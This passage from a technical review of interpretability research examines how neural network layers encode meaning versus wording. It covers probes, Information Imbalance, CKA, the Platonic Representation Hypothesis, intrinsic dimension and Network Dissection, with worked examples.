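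A linear probe for token identity did worst at around the same depth as the dip, then partly recovered before declining again near the end. Li and Subramani found a steadier decline, but they predicted lemmas rather than exact tokens. Wording can distort the distances between texts most where individual words are hardest to identify, because a layer could lose the difference between "car" and "van" and still place two texts close together if both mention a vehicle, a colour and a street. A probe's failure to identify exact words is therefore weak evidence that a layer represents meaning rather than wording.

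Shared words also affect applications. BERTScore, a widely used measure of summary quality, compares texts using a language model's token vectors. In 64% of cases, it scored a distractor full of the right words at least as highly as the real summary. In another experiment, Rizwan and colleagues edited a fact in a model and then asked about unrelated facts. The top answer changed for 57% of the prompts worded like the edited one and for 49% of those worded differently, so most of the damage did not depend on wording.

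### Compression and the best layer

*Layer by Layer* (Skean et al., 2025) argues that intermediate layers often make better embeddings than the last one, and that the best layers are those where the model compresses its input most. It measures compression by prompt entropy, which describes how spread out a single prompt's token vectors are. The simplest version divides the vectors' total squared length among their perpendicular main directions and takes the entropy of the shares. The result is 0 if all the vectors point the same way and 2 bits if they spread equally over four directions. The calculation uses no labels, and vectors with random directions would have a high entropy, so the measure can indicate meaning only if it correlates with performance on semantic tasks.

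Rizwan and colleagues found the same fall and rise in entropy but the opposite relation to meaning. Their models did poorly on most semantic tasks near the point of lowest entropy and did best in later layers, after entropy had begun to rise. One of their embedding models, which lets every token draw on the whole text, showed a similar dip in performance even though its entropy stayed roughly constant. Compression therefore can't be the only cause of the dip.

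Both studies find that the last layer is often not the best one to probe for meaning. They disagree about whether the best layers are in the middle of the network or closer to the end, and counting directions is not enough to resolve this.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies ask their readers to find different things:

| Study | Property | Vector | Reader | Where the reader does best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
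| Li and Subramani | a word's base form | the word's last token | linear probe | first layers |
| Tikhomirova and Wulff | a word's associations | the word's own tokens | linear probe | a broad range before the last layer |
| Diego-Simón and colleagues | relations between entities | each entity's token | learned linear map | layers 12–15 of 32 |
| Rizwan and colleagues, triplets | whether two texts mean the same | a whole text | distance | later layers |

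Some of the results are compatible simply because a layer can encode features of individual words without encoding how the words combine. "The red car hit the blue van" and "the blue car hit the red van" contain the same words, with the same valence and concreteness, so a layer could encode those features perfectly and still treat the sentences as equivalent.

The polar probe and triplet results are harder to reconcile, because both concern relations. The probe recovers relations best at a relative depth of roughly 0.4 to 0.5, which overlaps with the region where distances between texts are most misleading. This may be because the two methods use the vectors differently. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that about 32 dimensions were enough for most of their probe's performance, and the vectors of Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096. If every dimension varied equally, those 32 would contribute less than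 1% of the squared distance between two vectors. A trained probe could therefore find the relations easily even if they hardly affect the overall distance.

This explanation doesn't cover all of Rizwan and colleagues' results. Scores also dipped on MTEB's classification tests, which train a small classifier on each layer that could learn to ignore irrelevant dimensions. Pooling may have caused that dip. Averaging over all tokens mixes the few vectors that hold a relation with many that don't, and in a decoder, the vectors of early tokens are computed without the later text. The last token's vector is computed from the whole text, but the model uses it to predict the next word. Neither method gives the vector of the entity that the relation concerns, which the polar probe uses.

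Model type matters as well. Tikhomirova and Wulff suggest that the evidence for a steady progression from surface to meaning comes mainly from encoders, and the evidence for a peak in the middle mainly from decoders. Jiang and colleagues found that in decoders, texts kept their nearest neighbours from one layer to the next more often in the last third of the network than in the first, while encoders showed almost no difference. But model type cannot settle the dispute about the middle layers, because Rizwan and colleagues found their dip in decoders, where Tikhomirova and Wulff's account predicts a peak. Individual models also vary widely within each type, and Niu and colleagues had already questioned whether layer depth is the best way to explain even BERT.

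The most informative next experiment would apply a trained probe and the distance measure to the same sentences in the same model. If the probe separated the paraphrases from the distractors at the layers where distance fails, the information would be present there in a few directions. If the probe failed too, the dip at those layers would be more than a side effect of measuring distance.

### Separating meaning from wording

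A trained network could pass both the random-label and untrained-network tests by learning useful patterns in word choice, so these tests do not show whether a layer encodes meaning or wording. Distinguishing the two requires sentences for which a probe relying on wording would give a different answer from one relying on meaning.

Four sentences are enough for a small version:

| | The dog does the biting | The child does the biting |
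| --- | --- | --- |
| Active | the dog bit the child | the child bit the dog |
| Passive | the child was bitten by the dog | the dog was bitten by the child |

There are three ways to pair these sentences: by column, which matches meaning; by row, which matches wording; and diagonally, which matches the noun that comes first but neither meaning nor wording. A layer whose distances follow meaning should place the column pairs closest together.

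At layer 0, the mean of the token vectors is the same for both sentences in a row, because they contain the same words. The distance between the two means is zero, so the embeddings always fail the test. Any success at a later layer must come from the network's processing of word order. A layer that encodes only which noun comes first also fails, because it would place the diagonal pairs closest together.

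The design also works for a trained probe. A researcher can train the probe on active sentences to identify who performs the action, such as the biter, and then test it on passive sentences with new nouns and verbs. The probe will transfer if it reads the roles, but it will get every passive sentence wrong if it has learned to pick the first noun.

Existing experiments include parts of this control. Some of Rizwan and colleagues' distractors swap who acts on whom, and the polar probe's descriptions mix "helps" with "is helped by". Diego-Simón and colleagues also tested new names and new relation words, but separately. Comparing a sentence with its translation is another way to remove most of the shared words, and it needs no labels.

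## Measures without labels: shared neighbourhoods and dimension

If a layer places two English sentences close together because of what they mean, it should also place their Italian translations close together. Researchers can run the same test on photographs and their captions, which share neither words nor pixels. The test uses only pairs of inputs and the distances between their representations, so researchers don't need to train a probe.

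The choice of pairs still determines what counts as meaning. Photographs of two different black widow spiders share a category, but usually not a pose or a background. A translation preserves much more, including the topic, the names and roughly the length, so agreement between translations can come from any of these.

### Nearest neighbours in the two-bit network

At layer 0 of the two-bit network, every input's nearest neighbours have the opposite answer. For example, the nearest neighbours of (0, 0) are (0, 1) and (1, 0). At layer 1, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) coincide, so each has a nearest neighbour with the same answer. The hidden states (0, 0) and (1, 1) are still closer to those two inputs than to each other. Every input has a nearest neighbour with the same answer only at the output.

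| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of inputs whose nearest neighbour has the same answer | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Bits about the answer usable by a logistic reader | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A logistic probe can recover the whole answer from layer 1 because it can use only the value of OR minus AND. A distance depends on every unit, so the states (0, 0) and (1, 1), which differ in both units, stay apart even though they have the same answer. Neighbours can therefore start to reflect a property at a later layer than the one where a probe can first read it.

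### Information Imbalance

Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking the information content of distance measures*, introduced a score for how well one set of distances predicts another. For each input i, find its nearest neighbour j in space A. Then look up the rank of j among the neighbours of i in space B, written r^B_ij, which is 1 if j is also the nearest there. The Information Imbalance from A to B is the average of these ranks over all N inputs, multiplied by 2/N:

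Δ(A → B) = (2/N) × average of r^B_ij over the pairs with r^A_ij = 1.

If A gives no information about B, the ranks are random and average N/2, so the score is 1. If the nearest neighbour is always the same in both spaces, every rank is 1 and the score is 2/N, which is close to 0 for a large dataset.

Suppose five beads, P to T, lie on a straight string at 0, 3, 5, 7.1 and 10.2 centimetres. Space A is the straight string. Space B is the same string bent into a circle with a small gap, so that the end beads P and T are closer to each other than to any other bead.

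| Bead | Nearest in A | Rank of that bead in B | Nearest in B | Rank of that bead in A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | Q | 2 | T | 4 |
| Q | R | 1 | R | 1 |
| R | Q | 1 | Q | 1 |
| S | R | 1 | R | 1 |
| T | S | 2 | P | 4 |

The ranks in B average 7/5 = 1.4, so Δ(A → B) = 2/5 × 1.4 = 0.56. The ranks in A average 11/5 = 2.2, so Δ(B → A) = 0.88. With five beads, the lowest possible score is 0.4 and the score expected by chance is 1. Beads that are close on the string stay close on the circle, but beads that are close across the gap are at opposite ends of the string.

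The two spaces are equivalent when both scores are low and unrelated when both are near 1. If only the score from A to B is low, A contains the information in B and more. The extra information can be meaningless. For example, distances in a plane predict distances along its horizontal axis better than the reverse, even if the vertical positions are pure noise.

### Neighbourhood overlap and CKA

Two widely used measures give the same value in both directions. Neighbourhood overlap is the share of an input's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both spaces, averaged over all inputs. For the beads with k = 1, it is 3/5, since only Q, R and S keep their nearest neighbour. When k is 10, a neighbour that is tenth nearest in one space and eleventh in the other is not counted as shared, so the overlap can be low even when the two spaces are similar. For unrelated spaces with N inputs, the overlap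 averages k/(N − 1).

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares all pairs of inputs at once. In its linear form, it subtracts the average representation, then computes the dot product of every pair of inputs. This gives one table for each space, K and L, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the tables when each is treated as one long vector:

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²).

CKA ranges from 0 to 1. Rotating a representation or scaling all of it by the same factor does not change its CKA, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains. In the two-bit network, the CKA with the output is 0 at layer 0, 0.45 at layer 1 and 1 at layer 2.

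*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) attributes CKA's popularity partly to its ability to match corresponding layers of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, which several other measures failed to do. But Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the expected CKA between unrelated representations of width d, measured on n inputs, grows in proportion to d/n. For the same number of inputs, wider layers therefore get higher scores even when they are unrelated. Width does not affect the chance level of neighbourhood overlap, which depends only on k and the number of inputs.

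### Translations in DeepSeek-V3

Researchers have used the Information Imbalance to compare representations of English sentences and their Italian translations at each layer of DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters.

The two sets of representations predicted each other poorly in the first layers, best in the central layers, and less well towards the end, though still better in the last layer than in the first. When the researchers shuffled the translations so that each English sentence had the wrong partner, the score was close to 1 at every layer.

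They tried three ways of representing a sentence: the last token's vector, the mean of the last 20 tokens' vectors, and those 20 vectors joined end to end. The mean gave the best scores, with a neighbourhood overlap of about 0.4, compared with 0.2 for the joined vectors and 0.1 for the last token. They conclude from this that semantic information is spread across many tokens. They also suggest that averaging helps by removing some information about token positions, which is irrelevant to meaning.

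All three measures had their best values in the same central region. With the joined vectors, CKA also showed very high similarity in the first layers, where the other two showed little. Each joined vector has 20 × 7,168 = 143,360 numbers, so this is probably the effect of width that Gröger and colleagues describe.

The curves for Spanish, Dutch, German and French were very close to the one for Italian. Hungarian had the same pattern but worse scores. In a wider comparison using another model, Qwen3-8B, a language's best (lowest) score correlated with its share of web content at −0.86, so languages with more online text matched English better. This figure excludes Chinese because the researchers thought their source gave it an unrealistically low share. Including Chinese weakens the correlation to −0.56, which could be due to chance because there are only twelve languages.

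Larger models also matched translations better. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored better than the 1-billion one, mainly in the inner layers, and DeepSeek-V3 scored best.

Unlike CKA and neighbourhood overlap, the directed scores can show whether one language predicts the other better than the reverse. In the middle layers of DeepSeek-V3, English and Italian predicted each other equally well. In the last quarter, English predicted Italian better than Italian predicted English. A smaller gap in the same direction appeared at a relative depth of about 0.2, and the first layers had a small gap in the opposite direction. The equal scores in the middle fit the idea that content there depends little on the language of the text, but they don't show whether the model uses English as an internal pivot.

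The researchers also gave the same English text to DeepSeek-V3 and Llama3-8B. The two models' representations matched very closely in the first layers, because identical text has identical surface properties. A low score is therefore evidence of meaning only when the paired inputs differ on the surface. In the second half of the networks, DeepSeek-V3's representations predicted Llama's much better than the reverse. The larger model's layers must contain distinctions that Llama's lack, but the score does not show whether those distinctions are semantic.

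### Pictures and captions

For vision models, the researchers paired 1,000 photographs with other photographs of the same class. DINOv2 is an encoder that other programs use as a source of image features. Image-GPT predicts a picture piece by piece, much as a language model predicts text. They then compared both models with DeepSeek-V3, using photographs from the Flickr30k collection and their captions. They fixed DeepSeek-V3 at a relative depth of about 0.6 and went through every layer of the vision models. The lowest scores were:

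| | DINOv2 | Image-GPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pictures of the same class | 0.35, at the last layer | 0.65, at a relative depth of 0.42 |
| From DeepSeek-V3 to the vision model | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| From the vision model to DeepSeek-V3 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Image-GPT's score for same-class pictures rose again to about 0.85 at its last layer. In both models, the layers that best matched two pictures of the same class also best matched pictures with captions. The researchers link the difference in these layers' depth to training, since DINOv2's final layer has to be useful for other tasks, while image-GPT's last layers have to predict low-level detail. Image-GPT's poorer scores can't be due to a smaller size, because it has 1.4 billion parameters and DINOv2 has about 300 million. But two models are too few to separate the effect of the training objective from that of their other differences.

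CLIP, whose two encoders were trained together to match pictures with captions, did poorly, scoring about 0.25. This was partly because CLIP can read only 77 tokens, and the five captions for each picture were often longer. On pictures with shorter captions, its score improved to 0.18, still worse than the 0.11 for DeepSeek-V3 and DINOv2. It is surprising that two models trained separately matched better than a pair trained for that purpose, though DeepSeek-V3 is far larger than CLIP's text encoder.

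### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that such matches are part of a general trend, in which networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and text are the shadows, and the networks recover the reality that produces them.

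Their theoretical argument concerns learners that judge whether two observations tend to occur close together in time. With enough capacity and data, such a learner ends up with representations f that satisfy

f(x_a) · f(x_b) = log [P(x_a | x_b) / P(x_a)] + constant,

where P(x_a | x_b) is the probability of observing x_a close in time to x_b. The right-hand side is high when two things occur together more often than chance would predict. If every event in the world produced exactly one picture and one caption, these probabilities would be the same for pictures and captions. A vision model and a language model would then arrive at the same table of similarities.

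Real pictures and captions don't correspond one to one. A caption leaves out most of what a picture shows, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no picture could easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that the information shared by pictures and captions limits how closely vision and language models can agree. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions brought language models closer to vision models.

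Huh and colleagues' main evidence comes from neighbourhood overlap on pictures and captions from Wikipedia. Language models that predicted text better also had higher overlap with vision models. With 10 neighbours among 1,024 pairs, the highest overlap was about 0.16, where chance is about 0.01 and the maximum is 1. They leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

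Two philosophical critiques question what the agreement would mean. *Reality and Practice* accepts that representations converge but argues that, in the mathematics, they converge to a co-occurrence statistic of the data, so the Platonic interpretation does not follow. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that, without a criterion for what fixes a representation's content, a spurious correlation could pass for a representation under the hypothesis. The same objection applies to single layers, because matching neighbourhoods show that two layers organise their inputs similarly, but not which property they organise them by.

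### How much agreement survives closer measurement

Gröger and colleagues questioned the evidence, identifying an effect of depth in addition to that of width. Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the best match. Two 32-layer models provide 1,024 comparisons, while two 10-layer models provide 100, and the highest of 1,024 chance results will usually exceed the highest of 100. Deeper models can therefore seem to agree more even when they have nothing in common. The same problem affects any search for the layer that best matches another model.

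Their remedy is to shuffle the pairs many times and repeat the whole analysis each time, including the search for the best match. If τ is a score that only 5% of the shuffled results exceed, the calibrated score is

(observed score − τ) / (maximum possible score − τ),

or 0 if the observed score is below τ.

Calibration reduced the correlation between agreement and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, but left it near 0.85 for neighbourhood overlap. The paper concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

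Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even the neighbours match only roughly. Among only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. Among millions, DINOv2 can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. For DINOv2 and the 3-billion-parameter language model OpenLLaMA, the overlap of the 10 nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 picture-caption pairs to 0.008 with 15 million.

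When Koepke and colleagues kept the number of neighbours at 1% of the dataset as it grew, the overlap remained stable. The trend for better language models to agree more with DINOv2 also depended on the number of neighbours. With a million pairs, the trend disappeared with 10 neighbours but returned with 1% of the dataset. Even with the original 1,024 pairs, recent models no longer followed the trend when the researchers measured ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge.

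Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the fall in overlap is at least partly due to scale, because 10 neighbours among millions are much closer to the query than 10 among a thousand. Scale can't explain all of it, since pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the same enlarged datasets. Shi and colleagues also question the calibration of CKA. For one family of language models, calibrating the best CKA match over all layers changed its correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared only the middle or last layers, calibrated CKA kept its original trend. They conclude that whether whole representations converge is still an open question.

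### Topic, names and length

The shuffled controls in these experiments rule out chance. But shuffling breaks every connection between a sentence and its translation at once, so it can't distinguish shared meaning from a shared topic, name or length.

Topic alone could produce good scores. Suppose two layers encode only which of ten equally common topics a text is about, and each layer arranges the texts within a topic at random. A text's nearest neighbour in one layer then shares its topic, so in the other layer that neighbour ranks among the closest tenth of the texts, at about N/20 on average. The Information Imbalance is 2/N × N/20 = 0.10, the same as the best score between DeepSeek-V3 and DINOv2.

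The neighbourhood overlap that Huh and colleagues found requires only slightly more agreement between models. With 16 equally common topics, each topic has 64 of the 1,024 pairs. If each model picks 10 neighbours at random from the other 63 pairs on the same topic, the expected overlap is 10/63, or about 0.16. The overlap would stay at about 0.16 in a larger dataset if the number of neighbours remained at 1% of the total, much as Koepke and colleagues observed.

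But sharing just 16 topics would give an overlap of about 0.00001 with 10 neighbours among 15 million pairs, far below the measured 0.008. Koepke and colleagues report that most of the matches that survived in the larger datasets were near-duplicates they had failed to remove. Their results within categories are better evidence of finer agreement. For pictures in the same class with detailed captions, they compared how vision and language models ranked the distances between pairs of inputs. The correlation between these rankings reached 77 to 85% of the correlation between vision models. The models therefore share more than broad categories, at least when the captions describe the details.

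Translation often leaves names unchanged, but matching spellings can't explain the results for DeepSeek-V3, because agreement was weakest in the first layers, where individual words are usually easiest to identify. Qwen3-8B showed a similar pattern for Russian and Chinese, which use non-Latin scripts. A model could still recognise "Москва" as Moscow and group all sentences about Moscow together in both languages.

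Translation also preserves which concepts a sentence mentions. A layer that does not encode who did what could still get an excellent score by making "the dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog" neighbours in both languages. This may explain why the middle layers do so well with translations, even though Rizwan and colleagues found that distances in the middle of language models often fail to separate a paraphrase from a distractor with the same words.

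A stricter control would swap translations only between sentences with the same topic, the same names and a similar length. If a layer encodes only these properties, its score would stay about the same after the swap, so any worsening would measure what else the layer encodes. Gröger and colleagues note that their calibration requires similarly restricted shuffles when the data form groups.

### Estimating intrinsic dimension

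Neighbours can also show how many directions a layer's representations vary in. A vector of 4,096 activations is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, but the points for real inputs occupy only a small part of that space. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions needed to describe where the points lie within a small region. A curved wire in a room has an intrinsic dimension of 1 because one number specifies a position along it, even though the wire bends through three dimensions.

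A simple way to estimate it uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the space within a distance r grows in proportion to r^d. When d is large, going slightly further adds a lot of space, so the second neighbour tends to be barely further away than the first. If the points are spread evenly over this small region, the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ follows

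P(μ > m) = m^(−d).

Half of the ratios are then above 2 in one dimension, above 1.41 in two and above 1.07 in ten. The value of d that best fits N observed ratios is

d = N / Σ ln μᵢ.

For three points with ratios of 1.05, 1.10 and 1.20, their logarithms add up to 0.326, so the estimated dimension is 3/0.326, or about 9.2. A real estimate uses thousands of points.

The estimated dimension depends on the scale of measurement. At small scales, noise in a representation can raise the estimate, just as a thin wire looks one-dimensional from afar but has visible thickness up close. At large scales, the curvature of the surface distorts the estimate. The GRIDE method therefore compares the distances to each point's k-th and 2k-th neighbours. Researchers can then vary k to find a range over which the estimate hardly changes.

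Skean and colleagues found compressed layers using prompt entropy, which also counts directions, but among the tokens of a single prompt. Intrinsic dimension describes how the representations of many different inputs are arranged, so a layer can be low on one measure and high on the other.

### The high-dimensional phase in language models

In 2019, Ansuini and colleagues used the two-neighbour method to find that image networks represent pictures in far fewer dimensions than their layers have activations. In 2023, Valeriani and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension across the layers of transformers for images and proteins, with a preliminary test on one language model. The dimension rose to an early peak and then fell to a low point, where they found that semantic information was concentrated.

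In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion about language. They studied five language models, each with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token, using 20-token sequences from three text collections. They represented each sequence by its last token's vector.

The intrinsic dimension was in the tens at most, but it had a clear peak in every model. In four of the models, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. A second peak appeared near the end and was usually smaller, though in OLMo it was as high as the first.

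When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens of the text, the dimension stayed low at every layer. The peak was also absent from untrained models, and in Pythia it grew during training. The peak therefore depends on both training and word order. Shuffling disrupts grammar and common phrases as well as meaning, so this experiment doesn't show which of them produces the peak.

Their probes address this more directly. Two tasks concerned the surface of the sentence: its length, and which of 1,000 given words it contained. Accuracy on both fell before or during the peak. The fall for length also makes it less likely that length accounts for the agreement between translations in the middle layers. The other three tasks were to detect whether

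- two neighbouring words had changed places
- two clauses were in the wrong order, so that "at first she'd frightened me" came after the narrator's decision to treat her normally
- a random word had replaced a noun or verb, as in "The people needed a sense of chalk and tranquility".

Accuracy on these tasks rose to about its highest level during the peak and then stayed fairly constant. Probes for whether a film review was positive and whether a comment was toxic followed the same pattern. With shuffled labels, the probes for the five sentence tasks performed at chance.

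OPT provides the most useful comparison because its peak comes about ten layers later than in the other models. In OPT, length also remained readable into later layers, and the more abstract tasks reached their highest accuracy later. If the probes' results depended only on depth, OPT should have matched the other models.

Representations also differed most clearly from the input around the peak, where nearest-neighbour sequences tended to be far apart in the first layer, which mainly reflects the last token. The peak layers of different models predicted one another's neighbourhoods well. This agreement could come from shared surface properties, since the models received identical text, but those properties had become harder to decode with probes.

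Models with an earlier peak tended to predict text better. Across 15 combinations of model and text collection, the rank correlation between the start of the peak and average next-token surprisal was 0.65. The combinations come from only five models, each paired with three text collections, so they are weaker evidence than 15 separate models would be.

### Why a change of shape does not establish meaning

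Cheng and colleagues associate abstract content with a peak in intrinsic dimension, and Valeriani and colleagues associate it with a valley, so a researcher can't locate that content from intrinsic dimension alone. The findings may differ partly because the two groups tested for content in different ways. Cheng and colleagues trained probes on the last token, while Valeriani and colleagues averaged the tokens and used a nearest-neighbour classifier. As in the two-bit network, a probe can find a property before the neighbours reflect it. A probe could therefore detect the same content at the peak, even if that content begins to dominate the distances only in the valley.

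This explanation fits one comparison only loosely. The translation experiment averaged tokens and used nearest neighbours, as Valeriani and colleagues did. Its best region in Llama 3.1-8B included a relative depth of about 0.59, roughly layer 19 of 32. That is close to the end of the dimension peak in the similar Llama-3-8B, so the neighbours match closely before the valley begins or just as it begins.

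A more basic problem is that the intrinsic dimension doesn't depend on which input produced which point. Randomly reassigning a layer's vectors to the sentences would leave the points in the same places, so the dimension would not change. But a probe could no longer predict anything about a new sentence, and the Information Imbalance between translations would rise to about 1.

Adding independent noise along 20 new directions can also raise the dimension without adding content. A layer would have a dimension of 1 if it placed all sentences on a line by length, or if it placed them on a line from the most negative to the most positive. The link between dimension and abstraction therefore depends on evidence from the probes and from the models' agreement with one another.

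Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the link is not yet known to be causal. To test it, they propose removing layers inside and outside the peak, and limiting the number of dimensions a layer can use while the model processes language. If limiting the dimensions at the peak impaired a model's handling of clause order more than the same limit elsewhere, this would be evidence that the model needs the extra dimensions for abstract content.

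## Counting concepts and features layer by layer

Intrinsic dimension counts a layer's directions without showing what any of them represents. Another approach compares the parts of a layer with a list of concepts and counts the matches. Belfiore and colleagues did this for cells that represent propositions, but their networks had only a few possible answers. Photographs allow much longer lists because people have labelled large collections of them in detail.

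### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, applied this idea to convolutional networks, where each unit runs the same small filter across the whole image, producing a map of where it is active. They assembled an image set called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts (colours, textures, materials, object parts, objects and scenes). Most of the labels mark the exact pixels a concept covers.

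For each unit, they set a threshold that its activity exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. They then compared the region above the threshold with the region each concept covers, using a score called intersection over union:

IoU = positions in both regions ÷ positions in at least one

Suppose a unit's region covers 500 positions, dogs cover 700, and 100 positions are in both. The IoU is 100/1,100, or 0.09. A unit counts as a detector if its IoU is above 0.04, and it receives only the label that fits best. A layer's score is the number of different concepts its units detect, so ten dog detectors count once.

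The IoU threshold is only 0.04, but a unit with a low IoU can still be informative. In a later network, a unit with an IoU of 0.09 for aeroplanes could distinguish pictures of aeroplanes from pictures of other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The method is stricter with common concepts. If a colour covers more than an eighth of all positions, a unit that is active at only 0.5% of positions can't reach 0.04, even if the colour is present everywhere the unit is active.

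In the two-bit network, the best IoU with "the bits differ" is 1/3 at layer 0, 2/3 at layer 1 (for the OR unit) and 1 at the output.

### The counts by layer

The extended version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), includes counts for AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, trained here to recognise places. People looked at the picture regions that activated each unit most and described what they had in common. The table includes only the units whose descriptions other people accepted:

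| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All units | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Units people could describe | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |

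Colour and texture units make up nearly all the describable units in layer 1 and fewer than a fifth in layer 5. Layer 4 has the most object units, but it also has 50% more units in total than layer 5. Object units make up 2% of all units in layer 1, 9% in layer 2, 28% in layer 3, 33% in layer 4 and 45% in layer 5, with the largest increase between layers 2 and 3.

People accepted Network Dissection's automatic labels for 37% of the describable units in layer 1 and 71% in layer 5. They accepted 82% of the descriptions written by other people for layer 1 and 91% for layer 5. The automatic method is therefore least reliable in the first layer, partly because the Broden dataset has too few suitable colours and textures.

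In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) repeated the analysis with 1,825 concepts, using a trained image-labelling model instead of people to locate them. In the classifier VGG-16, the last convolutional layer had units for 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part. Two layers earlier, there were units for 28 kinds of object and 25 kinds of part, the most kinds of part in any layer.

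They also studied a network that generates pictures of kitchens from random numbers. The fifth of its 15 convolutional layers matched the most kinds of object and part. As with image-GPT, the last layers have to produce low-level detail, so the number of concepts falls towards the output.

### Rotating a layer

Bau, Zhou and colleagues also tested whether concepts belong to individual units or to the layer as a whole. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer, so that each new unit was a weighted mixture of all the old ones. The new units detected 80% fewer distinct concepts.

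The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can reverse it. As a further check, the extended study retrained the layers above AlexNet's convolutional layers, once on the original representation and once on a rotated one. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original representation and to 51.7% with the rotated one.

The rotation changed the count, which would not have happened if concepts were spread evenly over all directions, so training must tend to align concepts with individual units. The count therefore depends on this alignment as well as on content, unlike a linear probe's score or the Information Imbalance, which the rotation would not change.

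Training can have a similar effect without deliberate rotation. AlexNet trained with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, had far fewer detectors than the standard version but slightly higher accuracy (50.5% compared with 50.0%). A layer with few detectors may therefore contain as many concepts as a layer with many.

### Units that respond to several concepts

Giving each unit a single label also hides the fact that some units respond to more than one thing. In GoogLeNet, another image classifier, one unit responded to both horses and dogs, and another to both white ellipsoids and jets. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) attributes such units to superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own direction.

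For example, two units can represent three concepts if a dog produces the activations (1, 0), a car (0, 1) and a flower (0.7, 0.7). This works well as long as few concepts occur together. A picture with both a dog and a car would produce (1, 1), which could be mistaken for a strong response to a flower. Network Dissection would find at most two concepts in this layer, because it gives each unit only one label.

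### Comparing whole layers with word meanings

Comparing the whole layer with a separate model of meaning avoids depending on individual units. *The Emergence of Semantics in Neural Network Representations of Visual Information* (Dharmaretnam and Fyshe, 2018) makes this comparison with word vectors, which a simple model learns from text so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. The study uses 166 concepts that have both pictures and word vectors.

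At each layer, they correlated every concept's picture with the pictures of the other concepts, which gave each concept a profile of similarities. They made a second set of profiles from the word vectors. Their "2 vs. 2" test takes two concepts, such as dog and bus, and checks whether the profiles agree better when correctly paired than when swapped:

r(dog picture, dog word) + r(bus picture, bus word) > r(dog picture, bus word) + r(bus picture, dog word)

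Here r is the correlation between two profiles, and the pass rate expected by chance is 50%. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 passed 94% and 93% of the tests at their last layers. Inception-v3 reached its highest score, 90%, several layers before the end. Even VGG-16's first layer scored above chance, perhaps because man-made objects tend to have straighter lines than natural ones.

A layer can reach these scores with less detail than they suggest. If it only sorts the concepts into eight groups of equal size, such as mammals and vehicles, it could pass every test on concepts from different groups and half of the tests on concepts from the same group, for a total of 1 − 1/16, or about 94%.

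*Words as a window* (Dharmaretnam, Foster and Fyshe, 2021) extended the test to several hundred concepts. Scores generally rose with depth but dipped clearly in some places, such as inside the residual blocks of ResNet-50. Scores recovered at the end of each block, where a residual connection adds back the block's input.

The same study trained a network called FractalNet on pictures with shuffled labels until it matched those labels on 99.9% of the training pictures. Its word-vector scores stayed low, which showed that it had memorised arbitrary labels. Its accuracy on new pictures, only about 1%, would have shown this too.

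Dharmaretnam and Fyshe also looked at 36 pictures that VGG-16 had misclassified. They compared each picture's profile with the word profiles for the correct class and for the class the network had chosen. At the 8th and 11th of the 16 layers, the pictures' profiles were closer to the correct class on average (p = 0.048). The difference disappeared by the last layer. This suggests that some intermediate layers contained information about the correct class, but the sample is small and the result only just reaches the usual significance threshold.

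The 2021 study used a larger sample of 596 pictures, each altered slightly to make Inception-v3 choose a particular wrong class. On average, the early layers were closer to the true class and the late layers were closer to the wrong one. The similarity between the altered pictures and the originals weakens this as evidence about meaning, because early layers would stay closer to the true class even if they encoded only surface properties.

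### Interactions between parts of the input

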